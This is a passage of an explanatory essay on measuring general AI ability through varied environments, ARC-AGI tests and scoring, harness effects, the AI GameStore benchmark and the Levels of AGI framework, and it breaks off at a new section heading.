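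It is hard to tell from SIMA 2's successes alone how much of its ability comes from playing varied games, because Gemini had already learned from text about things the agent needed, such as axes and trees for chopping wood. The same uncertainty affects the language models that developers now train by reinforcement learning on many kinds of work, such as mathematics, programming and using websites. If such a model copes with an unfamiliar website, it may have learned a general skill from its varied training, or it may be relying on knowledge from text. A fair comparison would train two copies of one model for equally long, one in a few environments and the other in many, and then test both in a new environment. AdA's task pools come close to this design, but AdA had no knowledge from text, so the size of the benefit may be different for models that have it.

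### Are environments the limiting factor?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the choice of training environment could determine how soon anyone builds AGI. His post, *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, describes the "hard paths hypothesis", the view that few environments would push a learning system towards general intelligence. Ngo was very uncertain about it but found it plausible. Training rewards a system for doing well on its current task and doesn't directly reward methods that would also work on later tasks, so the system may learn only a narrow skill.

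Evolution produced general intelligence without anyone designing the environment, but Ngo thinks this shows less than it seems to. Only a generally intelligent species could ask how common environments that produce general intelligence are, and it would find that its own had been good enough even if such environments were extremely rare. If other animals got brains with as many neurons as ours, without any added weight or energy use, and then evolved for a hundred million years, he expects that most would still not reach advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Some are too solitary to gain much from language, and others have no limbs fit for using tools.

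One commenter replied that a lack of environments was clearly not holding the field back. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a Go simulator, and more Atari games would not have helped with Montezuma's Revenge. The commenter added that researchers still had plenty of tasks their systems couldn't do. Ngo answered that an unsolved task is useful only if working on it leads towards general intelligence. He asked whether researchers with 10,000 times as much computing power, and algorithms ten years ahead, would know what to train on. He conceded that his case was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades.

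The later XLand experiments support both sides. An agent failed at the chasm when it had never met anything like it in training, and an agent failed the tool task when it had met such situations only extremely rarely, as Ngo would expect. But the network with the older memory had the same tasks available as the successful networks and still failed to adapt, so the environment can't have been the only limit.

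Another commenter thought that training on text had already solved much of the problem. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had acquired many human-like concepts just by learning to predict human writing, and the commenter thought it was limited by its design rather than its environment. Text records what people have done in hospitals, courts and kitchens, so a system trained on it learns about a wider range of situations than any simulator offers. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 had made the environment seem less important to him, but he still doubted that a system could learn to reason from text prediction alone.

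Six years later, general-purpose models solve research-level mathematics problems, so a shortage of suitable environments has not stopped them from learning to reason. That doesn't quite refute Ngo, because developers now supplement text prediction with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and somebody has to supply those problems. The models seem to have gained breadth from text and practice at getting things right from purpose-built tasks.

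### One rich world or many varied ones

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues hypothesised that an agent could develop general intelligence by pursuing one simple reward in a single environment, if that environment were rich enough. A squirrel that only wants food still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. Similarly, an artificial agent that only has to keep its battery charged might need a wide range of abilities if its surroundings were demanding enough. Silver and colleagues gave no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need.

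The contrast between XLand and the Earth depends partly on how we count environments. The Earth is one environment, but it contains hospital wards, film crews and law firms, each of which could be a separate environment in a test. Four thousand XLand worlds have far less variety than one city. The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of breadth unless we also know how much each contains.

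More importantly, an agent in a single world can often choose its own problems. For example, a squirrel doesn't need a good memory if it lives in a park where visitors leave nuts every day. Ngo makes a similar point about animals that become good enough at exploiting others to have no further use for intelligence. When tasks are separate, a designer can remove the easy ones and make the agent face the rest, as XLand does with its selection rules.

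Avalon, a test suite by Albrecht and colleagues, combines the two ideas. The agent has the same aim in all 20 tasks, to stay alive by finding food and avoiding dangers, and the same reward, the change in its energy. Only the surroundings differ. In one task the agent has to build a bridge to reach food beyond a chasm, and in another it has to stack boxes to reach food on a high ledge. The agent therefore needs many skills to earn the same kind of reward, but only because the designers put the food out of easy reach. Agents that Albrecht and colleagues trained with standard methods made progress on most of the tasks, but did far worse than people who played the same game in virtual reality.

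## ARC-AGI: new tasks in one fixed format

The XLand agent AdA adapted to new tasks within minutes, but it had already played for more than 400 simulated years. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a test should take such preparation into account. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but hardly able to generalise. A longer list of known tasks doesn't help, because developers can train the system on the extra ones or build in the knowledge they require. This argument is the strongest rival to the case for breadth, because it implies that the number of things a system can do matters less than how efficiently it learns something that nobody prepared it for.

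### Skill and what it cost to acquire

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how hard it is to get from these to the new tasks. Suppose two systems schedule a law firm's meetings equally well, but one trained on ten million law-firm calendars while the other watched the firm's secretary for a morning. A test of skill would give them the same score, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent, provided it didn't start with more knowledge of law firms.

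The argument is a good objection to testing on a large set of familiar tasks, such as the 57 Atari games, but it doesn't show that one kind of new task is enough. A program that encodes the usual tricks of puzzle designers might solve a new puzzle from two examples and still be unable to learn anything else. Chollet's definition measures efficiency over a stated scope of tasks, so the choice of tasks matters, as it does for Goldfeder and colleagues' measure of learning speed.

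The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded in 2024, runs the tests that grew out of his paper. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition requires breadth as well as efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence.

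### Puzzles on coloured grids

Chollet introduced his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver must find the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. For example, the inputs might contain several blue outlines on a black background. In the outputs, yellow fills every closed outline, while outlines with a gap stay empty. Solving this requires only a grasp of inside and outside. The designers restricted all the puzzles to such "core knowledge" about objects and simple geometry, so that further knowledge would give little advantage.

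ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires longer reasoning. A puzzle in its style might have a key in one corner that pairs each outline colour with a fill colour, and a red dot that reverses the pairs. People take about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

For five years these puzzles exposed a weakness that many other tests missed. Language models kept improving on other benchmarks as developers gave them more data and computing power, but they did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize says the same kind of reasoning made later models useful for programming. This history is a good argument for testing systems on new tasks. By November 2026 the best models had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

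### Specialists in unfamiliar puzzles

Several programs built only for these puzzles did quite well, so new tasks alone are not enough to defeat specialised systems. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, the best approach in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a neural network on each puzzle's examples before it answers.

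NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The team trained a specialist model on artificially generated puzzles. It had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared that March, eWeek reported far lower scores for two general-purpose models: 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

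An even simpler specialist, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, won the preview contest for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in the summer of 2025. It used a four-layer network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and it scored 12.58%. When the full test appeared in March 2026, the best general-purpose model scored only 0.50%, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the preview had just three hidden games. StochasticGoose showed little sign of understanding the games. ARC Prize describes its method as exploring as many actions as possible in the hope of winning by chance.

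General-purpose models can also become specialists through practice. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, any hidden puzzle will probably be close to one the model has practised. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with both grid tests, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while working on a puzzle. ARC-AGI uses these colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours that the numbers stood for. This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but not how much it had practised. Keeping the puzzles secret protects a test against memorised answers, but not against practice in the format.

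### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 game-like environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. An AI system is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. Suppose one key moves a small square, which turns red when it crosses a red patch. After bumping into a red wall a few times, the player may discover that only a red square can pass through. A later level might combine this rule with another. The player therefore has to explore and work out what counts as winning, neither of which the grid puzzles required. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

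According to *Schema* (2026), ARC Prize has published 25 of the environments, which together contain 183 levels. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, under agreements that the companies will not keep the data. It reserves the remaining 55 for its contest.

The designers also wanted the games to differ. For any two games, they compared the length of a single program that solves both with the combined length of two programs that solve one each. They considered the games too similar if the single program was at least 50% shorter. This measure of diversity depends on what a player has to do, whereas XLand's only compared goals.

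However, the threshold is very lenient. Suppose the shortest possible program for each game has 200 lines. A program that solves both games must also have at least 200 lines, so it can be at most 50% shorter than the two separate programs, which total 400 lines. Taken literally, the rule rejects two such games only if one program can solve both without any extra lines. In practice, it may reject more pairs, since programmers rarely find the shortest solution.

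To make winning by luck harder, the designers require that random play succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts. They allow exceptions for the easy first levels. In the game ls20, for example, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

### How the scoring works

A level's score depends on the number of actions the AI system takes, a, and a human baseline, h:

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. But on the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline, so a model that needs 100 actions would be stopped at 50 and score nothing. The lowest possible score there for a completed level is therefore 4%.

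At launch, the ratio was capped at 1 and the baseline was the second-best human. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the foundation raised the cap to 1.15 and made the median human the baseline. A model can now make up for a slow level by beating the baseline on another level of the same game. The formula allows a level score of up to 1.15², or 132%, although the technical report's text gives the maximum as 115%. In either case, no game can contribute more than 100%.

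Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that completes three levels at the baseline speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. The total score is the mean across games, so, like the capped mean for Atari, it can hide complete failures on individual games.

The human comparison is stricter than the launch announcement that "Humans score 100%" (ARC Prize, 2026) suggests, because the baseline includes only people who finished. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. If three of the ten players finish a level in 20, 30 and 90 actions and the other seven fail, the baseline is 30.

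Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. In a forum post, momom2 objects that the metric defines humans as 100% and makes it hard to measure performance above the human level. The first complaint seems fair, because a score of 100% corresponds to people who solved the games, and a typical tester would fall well short of it.

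### What a harness can add

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize originally tested every model with the same minimal harness and no tools. It worried that designers would build their own knowledge of the games into a harness, so that the score would partly measure the designers' intelligence. For example, ARC Prize describes a contest entry called Reki with hard-coded rules for clicking on small, button-like shapes in rare colours.

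The foundation tested this concern by hiring researchers to build harnesses around a few games. In a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that success with such a harness doesn't carry over from seen to unseen games, and The Decoder described the 97.1% as a result on a known environment.

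That description seems too simple. ARC Prize itself says the researchers built their harnesses for ls20, ft09 and vc33, when they had no access to the other public games. TR87 isn't one of those three. If it was new to them, the Duke harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. This shows that a harness may not transfer reliably, but not that harnesses help only on games their designers have seen.

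The Duke harness let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, so part of the gain may have come from better memory. Bigio and Sanders found that memory had a large effect on the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material (compaction), its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

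ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and to compact long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt, gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

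Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. It also reports that, with a harness from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because they all work under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness probably better shows what a complete system can learn, since people playing a game also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize says the adapter manages memory but adds no strategy for the games, unlike a harness with hard-coded rules for clicking.

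### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The table shows leading results on the semi-private games in 2026, with the March score recalculated under the April rules.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Common to all companies | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Common to all companies | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Common to all companies | 30.16% |
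| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not specified | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not specified | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not specified | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not specified | 100.00% |

ARC Prize lists the last four scores without naming a harness. Its entry for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores may well come from that harness too. The benchmark is now saturated at the top.

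ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker models, sometimes by a wide margin. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A weak harness could explain part of the drop. Even so, a model can evidently do very well on new puzzles in one format and fail almost completely at new games in another. This is a strong reason not to treat either format alone as a test of general learning ability.

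The scores can't show how much of the leading models' improvement came from better general learning and how much from practice on similar games. The technical report warned that developers could train on large numbers of lookalike environments, and the format has been public since the preview in July 2025. ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of over-preparation or leaked games. But the gap is hard to interpret because the April report calls the private games significantly more difficult, while the foundation's later testing policy says the public ones are harder.

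Kamradt found that Astra described unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This looks like real learning within each game, although a model could also have learned the technique by practising on similar games.

Astra improved less on other benchmarks. The Next Web reports that it scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Its ARC-AGI-3 score under the common conditions was eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The ability to learn new grid games can apparently improve much faster than average performance on other work, and ARC Prize itself declined to call Astra AGI.

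### What the games leave out

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test tied to one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this objection because its games are new to the player, who has to explore to discover both the rules and the goals. The argument for breadth involves situations an agent has not prepared for, and ARC-AGI-3 tests these more directly than Atari does, where an agent practises each game before the test.

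But every game uses the same small grid and similar controls. The games contain no language, and although some objects act as if they had goals, the games have no other learning agents to persuade or outwit. The designers expected people to finish a game within about 20 minutes, so a system never has to remember anything for months.

ARC Prize left out language and cultural symbols because they would favour systems that already know a lot over systems that learn quickly. That is sensible in a test of learning, but it makes the test a poor sample of what people do. Managing someone's calendar resembles ARC-AGI-3 in that the system has to discover a hidden rule, such as the owner's dislike of early starts. But a good assistant could ask the owner about it, and would have to phrase the question tactfully.

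The games also give unusually clear feedback, because a level ends as soon as the player solves it. According to the technical report, current reasoning models succeed mainly in fields that their training covers well and where a computer can check the answer exactly. By contrast, someone who moves a weekly call may not find out that it was a mistake until the contract comes up for renewal.

The tasks also lack time pressure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the scoring penalises exploratory actions quadratically but does not penalise computation between actions. A model could therefore think for an hour before each move and still get full marks, whereas in an environment with other agents, someone else could book the meeting room it needed during that hour.

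## AI GameStore: sampling the games people play

One organisation designed all the ARC-AGI-3 games, in a single format. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead propose sampling the games that people make for one another. They would judge how close a machine is to human-level general intelligence by how well it learns to play any such game, compared with typical people given the same amount of play. As a first step, they rebuilt 100 popular games and tested seven AI models and 106 people on them.

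### Why games that people enjoy

AI GameStore defines a human game as one that people design for people to play. It calls the set of all such games, including those nobody has made yet, the Multiverse of Human Games. A game's weight is how likely people are to create it and pass it on. Legg and Hutter's formula instead weights environments by program length, so most of its weight would go to games that nobody would build or enjoy.

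Ying and colleagues argue that people invent and spread games partly to prepare for life. Many species learn through play, and researchers have linked playing games to better spatial reasoning and control of attention. Games also reduce real activities to a manageable size. A strategy game can represent a war between several parties, and a role-playing game can represent the subtleties of social life. If games together exercise nearly every skill people need, a system that excels at all of them should have those skills.

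This is a better reason for choosing environments than program length, but it probably overstates what games cover. People also make games to pass the time or earn money, and an enjoyable game tends to leave out the tedious parts of the activity it imitates. For example, checking a ward rota for the fifth time takes patience and care, but a popular game is unlikely to include that kind of work.

In a 2026 paper, Julian Togelius, the New York University researcher who commented on SIMA 2, and his colleagues describe well-designed games as "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense", according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. Someone who sees a key and a locked door in a new game knows what to try, but a machine without that background knowledge might fail even if it learns quickly. That would be a flaw in a pure measure of learning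 ability such as Chollet's. It matters less in a test for human-level AI, because people rely on the same knowledge in most new situations.

### From the app store to the test

Ying and colleagues began with the top 100 games in each of five App Store categories in 15 countries, which makes 7,500 entries, presumably with many repeats. They added 500 independent games from Steam, a store for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored each game's suitability according to four conditions:

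- People can reasonably play it within a few minutes.
- A program in JavaScript, the language of web pages, can reproduce it.
- It has a measurable score.
- It doesn't require extensive special knowledge, as poker does.

One hundred games remained. The researchers couldn't use the originals because of copyright, and because the games run on different devices and often move too fast for a slow model. A model might also have seen them during training. So another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each game from its description. Every version had to work with a keyboard alone, allow pauses, award more points as the player advanced and have several levels of increasing difficulty.

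The first drafts of the games contained errors. A language model wrote scripts that pressed keys automatically, then fixed the errors they exposed. Next, a person played the game and described any remaining problems in ordinary language, and the model changed the code. This took an average of 4.7 rounds of about two minutes each, and the whole process took about half an hour per game. The testers were all co-authors of the paper, although they expect online recruits could do the same work.

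To check the copies, 25 people played the ten public ones and compared them with clips of the original games and of randomly chosen games. They rated the similarity of the rules and mechanics at 86 out of 100 for the originals and 17 for the random games. The copies are evidently recognisable, though a random game is easy to tell apart from a copy.

Players can also invent variants. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a single platform. In a variant, the cat can leave the platform to chase the mouse, but only when it has a line of sight, so the player has to consider what the cat can see. Two undergraduates produced variants of 30 games. Ying and colleagues did not include these variants in the experiment, but hope that new variants and newly released games will delay saturation.

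Finally, three of the authors rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of seven abilities. A game like *Flappy Bird*, where the player times a bird's flaps to pass through gaps, gets a 3 for coordination, while solitaire gets a 0. The raters agreed fairly closely before they discussed their differences.

### Two minutes per game

Each of the 106 participants played ten randomly assigned games for 120 seconds per game. Each game therefore had only ten or eleven players, so the human median for any single game is a rough estimate. The participants had never played these versions before and had no second session, although they could restart within the two minutes.

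The models also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused after every second. During each pause, the model received recent screenshots, its earlier actions and its own notes, then chose which keys to press in each fifth of the next second. Each model played every game three times, with 120 pauses each time. Many models took at least 20 minutes to complete the play that took a person two minutes.

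All seven models were from 2025. The best averaged 8.5% of the human median, by a method explained below. The differences among the top six were not statistically significant. The models scored below 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games. On most of the others they scored 10–30% of the median, and on a few easy ones they beat it.

Ying and colleagues describe some failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a puzzle where players sort coloured liquids into tubes, it kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the rules forbid. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. In a copy of *Angry Birds*, GPT-5.2 often fired horizontally, as if there were no gravity, or away from the target.

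The table shows the average demand for each ability and the models' scores on games where that ability was the main demand. The scores exclude two of the 100 games.

| Ability | Average demand (0–5) | Games where it is the main demand | Models' score (human median = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 2.23 | 17 | 15.5 |
| Coordination in space and time | 2.04 | 39 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 0.96 | 6 | 6.9 |
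| Planning | 0.95 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Learning hidden rules | 0.52 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 0.50 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Memory | 0.20 | 0 | none |
| Several abilities equally | | 30 | 4.7 |

Ying and colleagues name memory, planning and learning hidden rules as the models' greatest weaknesses. The evidence about memory is thin, however, because an average memory demand of 0.20 over 100 games means that at most 20 games required any memory.

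The models came close to human scores mainly on games that relied heavily on only one ability, and their scores fell sharply as the number of abilities increased. Ying and colleagues conclude that success requires combining abilities as well as having each one. That may be true, but the scores could also fall simply because each added demand is another chance to fail. If a model has a 70% chance of coping with each demand, and one failure ruins the game, it would succeed 70% of the time with one demand and 34% of the time with three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even if combining abilities added no difficulty.

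The one-second blocks might also have lowered the models' scores, since the models couldn't react to anything within a block, but slow reactions can't explain most of the gap. The models still scored only between 5.9 and 8.2 on games that needed little coordination, such as turn-based puzzles.

### What a score of 8.5 means

Ying and colleagues set the human median in each game to 100 and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. This greatly reduces the benefit of one very high score. System A from the Atari section scored 1000, 50, 20 and 10, which gives an ordinary mean of 270 but a geometric mean of about 56. System B scored 110, 105, 100 and 100, and both of its means are about 104.

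A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Ying and colleagues counted every score below 1 as 1. With so many near-zero scores, this choice has a large effect. A model that scored 30 on 65 games and 0 on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of about 9. With a floor of 0.1, its mean would be about 4. This model reaches 30% of the human score on most games, so a geometric mean of 8.5 doesn't mean that a model typically reaches 8.5%.

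Very high scores can still make up for failures. The researchers capped scores at 10,000, so a system that scored 10,000 on half the games and 1 on the other half would have a geometric mean of exactly 100. It would appear to match people while failing at half the games. None of the models came close to that, but anyone claiming human-level play in the future would need to show the whole distribution of scores, which Ying and colleagues also published.

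The seven models ranked in nearly the same order on the games as on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means an identical order). Ying and colleagues call this result preliminary because it involves only seven models. If it holds up, the games will add little information about which model is ahead, but they will still measure how far each model is from human performance.

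### Do language models fail at every new game?

Togelius and his colleagues claim more broadly that when a language model plays a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". They propose that a system should be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store, without training on them, after about as much practice as a person would need. *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, an article from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, puts that at perhaps tens of hours. This is much more demanding than playing a simplified copy for two minutes.

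They give a different reason for each kind of system. Reinforcement learning produces agents so closely fitted to one game that moving or recolouring objects can make them fail. Programs that plan by simulating moves, as chess programs do, need a fast and accurate simulation, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models learned mostly from text and have little experience of acting in a game and seeing what happens. When they do well at a famous game, they often depend on software built for that game.

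The same models are good at writing games. Togelius and his colleagues suggest that programming is like a game with clear rules and quick feedback, and that models have had a huge amount of practice at it. In NYU Tandon's interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius describes models that can write a playable game from one prompt but can't play one. Similarly, in AI GameStore, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the games, but Claude Opus 4.5, from the same company, reached only 7.7% of the human median when it played them.

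Some later results support Togelius. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) tested five models on 500 short tasks from ten Game Boy games, such as setting off a switch with a bomb. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3%. No model completed more than 22% of the tasks in *Deja Vu*, a detective story with a menu of tools, while GPT-5 mini completed 84% in *Bomberman Pocket*. The models often misjudged where things were on the screen, or failed to walk up to an object and use it. But several of these games are famous, so the tasks don't directly test the claim about unseen games.

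In a second experiment, Ashok and colleagues chose two fan-made Pokémon games with little documentation. Leading models correctly answered almost all questions about *Pokémon Red*, an official game, but fewer than 30% of questions about how to progress through the fan-made ones. An agent with a memory and several layers of planning failed to obtain a Pokémon, the first major milestone, in either fan-made game.

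The models also had trouble learning from experience. In each of the five series, Ashok and colleagues let agents practise on the first game without instructions or scores. In their most successful method, an agent earned a reward for reaching screens unlike those it had seen, and a model then turned the most surprising moments into a written guide. The guides improved task completion by 22% on some games but reduced it by 30% in the worst case. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) similarly reports little evidence that AI systems learned from earlier games when they repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game.

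But GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where it usually needed fewer actions than the median person, are strong evidence against a rule that language models fail at new games. The commercial models in the Game Boy study were all from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines, so the study's results may not apply to Astra. Even the 2025 models in AI GameStore made some progress on about two thirds of the games. "Almost certain failure" was fair only if failure meant doing worse than people, and by autumn 2026 it was too broad even in that sense. The phrase may still fit long commercial games, where a player has to act in real time and remember what happened hours ago.

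The AI GameStore scores are probably out of date for the same reason. The newest model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 12.5 on the ten public games, compared with 5.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. This is weak evidence of progress between the models, because Ying and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a program that lets a model work through long tasks, and Opus 4.5 in the ordinary harness. With only ten games, the margin of error around the older score also ran from 2 to 17. But Opus 4.6 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 only months before later models solved nearly all the games, so a similar jump on AI GameStore would not be surprising.

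### Can a sample stand for general ability?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues raised a more basic objection to such tests in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). They argued that every benchmark is a finite collection that somebody assembled in a particular context, so none can represent general ability, however large it is.

AI GameStore suggests that a tester could sample games the way a pollster samples people. A poll of a thousand people can support conclusions about millions because the pollster has defined the population and picked people from it at random. Suppose a system matches the median person in all 100 games of a random sample. If it would fall short in 3% of the games in the population, the chance of this result would be only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester could therefore be fairly confident that the system falls short in fewer than 3% of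 the games, whether the population contains a thousand games or a billion.

The reply is sound in principle and answers the point about finite size, but it supports conclusions only about the population that the tester sampled. The first 100 games are not a random sample of the Multiverse. Games that people have yet to invent could not be included, and the selection from existing games favoured popular ones and excluded those that take long to play, depend on special knowledge or lack a measurable score. A game about managing someone's calendar for a year, however good, would be ineligible on at least two of these grounds.

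Ying and colleagues checked how varied their sample was by comparing descriptions of their games with those of about 345,000 others. The closest matches came from 29 of the 31 largest genres, although stories, simulations, real-time strategy and quizzes were scarce. This is encouraging, but a description doesn't capture everything a game requires, so a 40-hour strategy game and a two-minute imitation could have nearly the same description.

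The harness pauses the game between moves, so the model has no time limit for thinking, as in ARC-AGI-3. But 45 of the 100 games depend on quick reactions or play out in real time, and a high score on these would not show that the model could play them without the pauses. Ying and colleagues accept this, and say that a system with human-level general intelligence should eventually play in real time.

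For anyone who thinks a broad test needs co-players, the most serious gap in AI GameStore is social play. Its games' average demand for social reasoning is 0.50 on a scale where 1 means noticing an enemy that moves back and forth on a platform, and 5 means leading a negotiation among people who hold different beliefs about one another. Melting Pot and the Concordia contest, despite their faults, test far more social reasoning. Giving social games more weight would do little to correct this, because social reasoning is the main demand in only one game.

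Ying and colleagues plan to add longer games and games with several agents. If each short game takes half an hour to repair, a small team could produce thousands within months. Longer and multi-agent games would probably take much more work, because a person can't repair a ten-hour game in two-minute rounds, and testing a negotiation game requires other players.

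## Ability profiles, and whether narrow scores already reveal breadth

AI GameStore chose its games first, then rated the abilities each one required. Other researchers first list the abilities that make up human intelligence, then find or write tests for each one. In this approach, breadth means covering the whole list, and a test need not involve an environment.

### A grid of performance and generality

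The "Levels of AGI" scheme separates how well a system performs from how many things it can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Position* after reviewing nine earlier definitions of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, for example, had suggested that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but replied that it must come with reliable performance. The table gives their levels, with the examples they chose in September 2023.

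| Level | Standard | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
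| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple programming but weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics, which put them at level 1. Physical tasks add to a system's generality, but no level requires them.

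The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's written English, for example, is compared with that of people fluent in English. To count as a competent AGI (level 2), a system would have to match the median translator at translation, the median bookkeeper at bookkeeping, and so on for most tasks. Hardly anyone could do that, so level 2 is well above a typical adult's performance.

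The grid has five levels of performance above "no AI" but only two columns for generality, so it can't distinguish a system that is competent at 60% of tasks from one competent at 95%. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count, how many a system must master and whether some should be compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to, including open-ended and interactive ones. They also stress learning new skills, understanding other people's minds and knowing when to ask for help. A calendar assistant, for example, should ask before cancelling a call that might be important.

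### Ten abilities with equal weights

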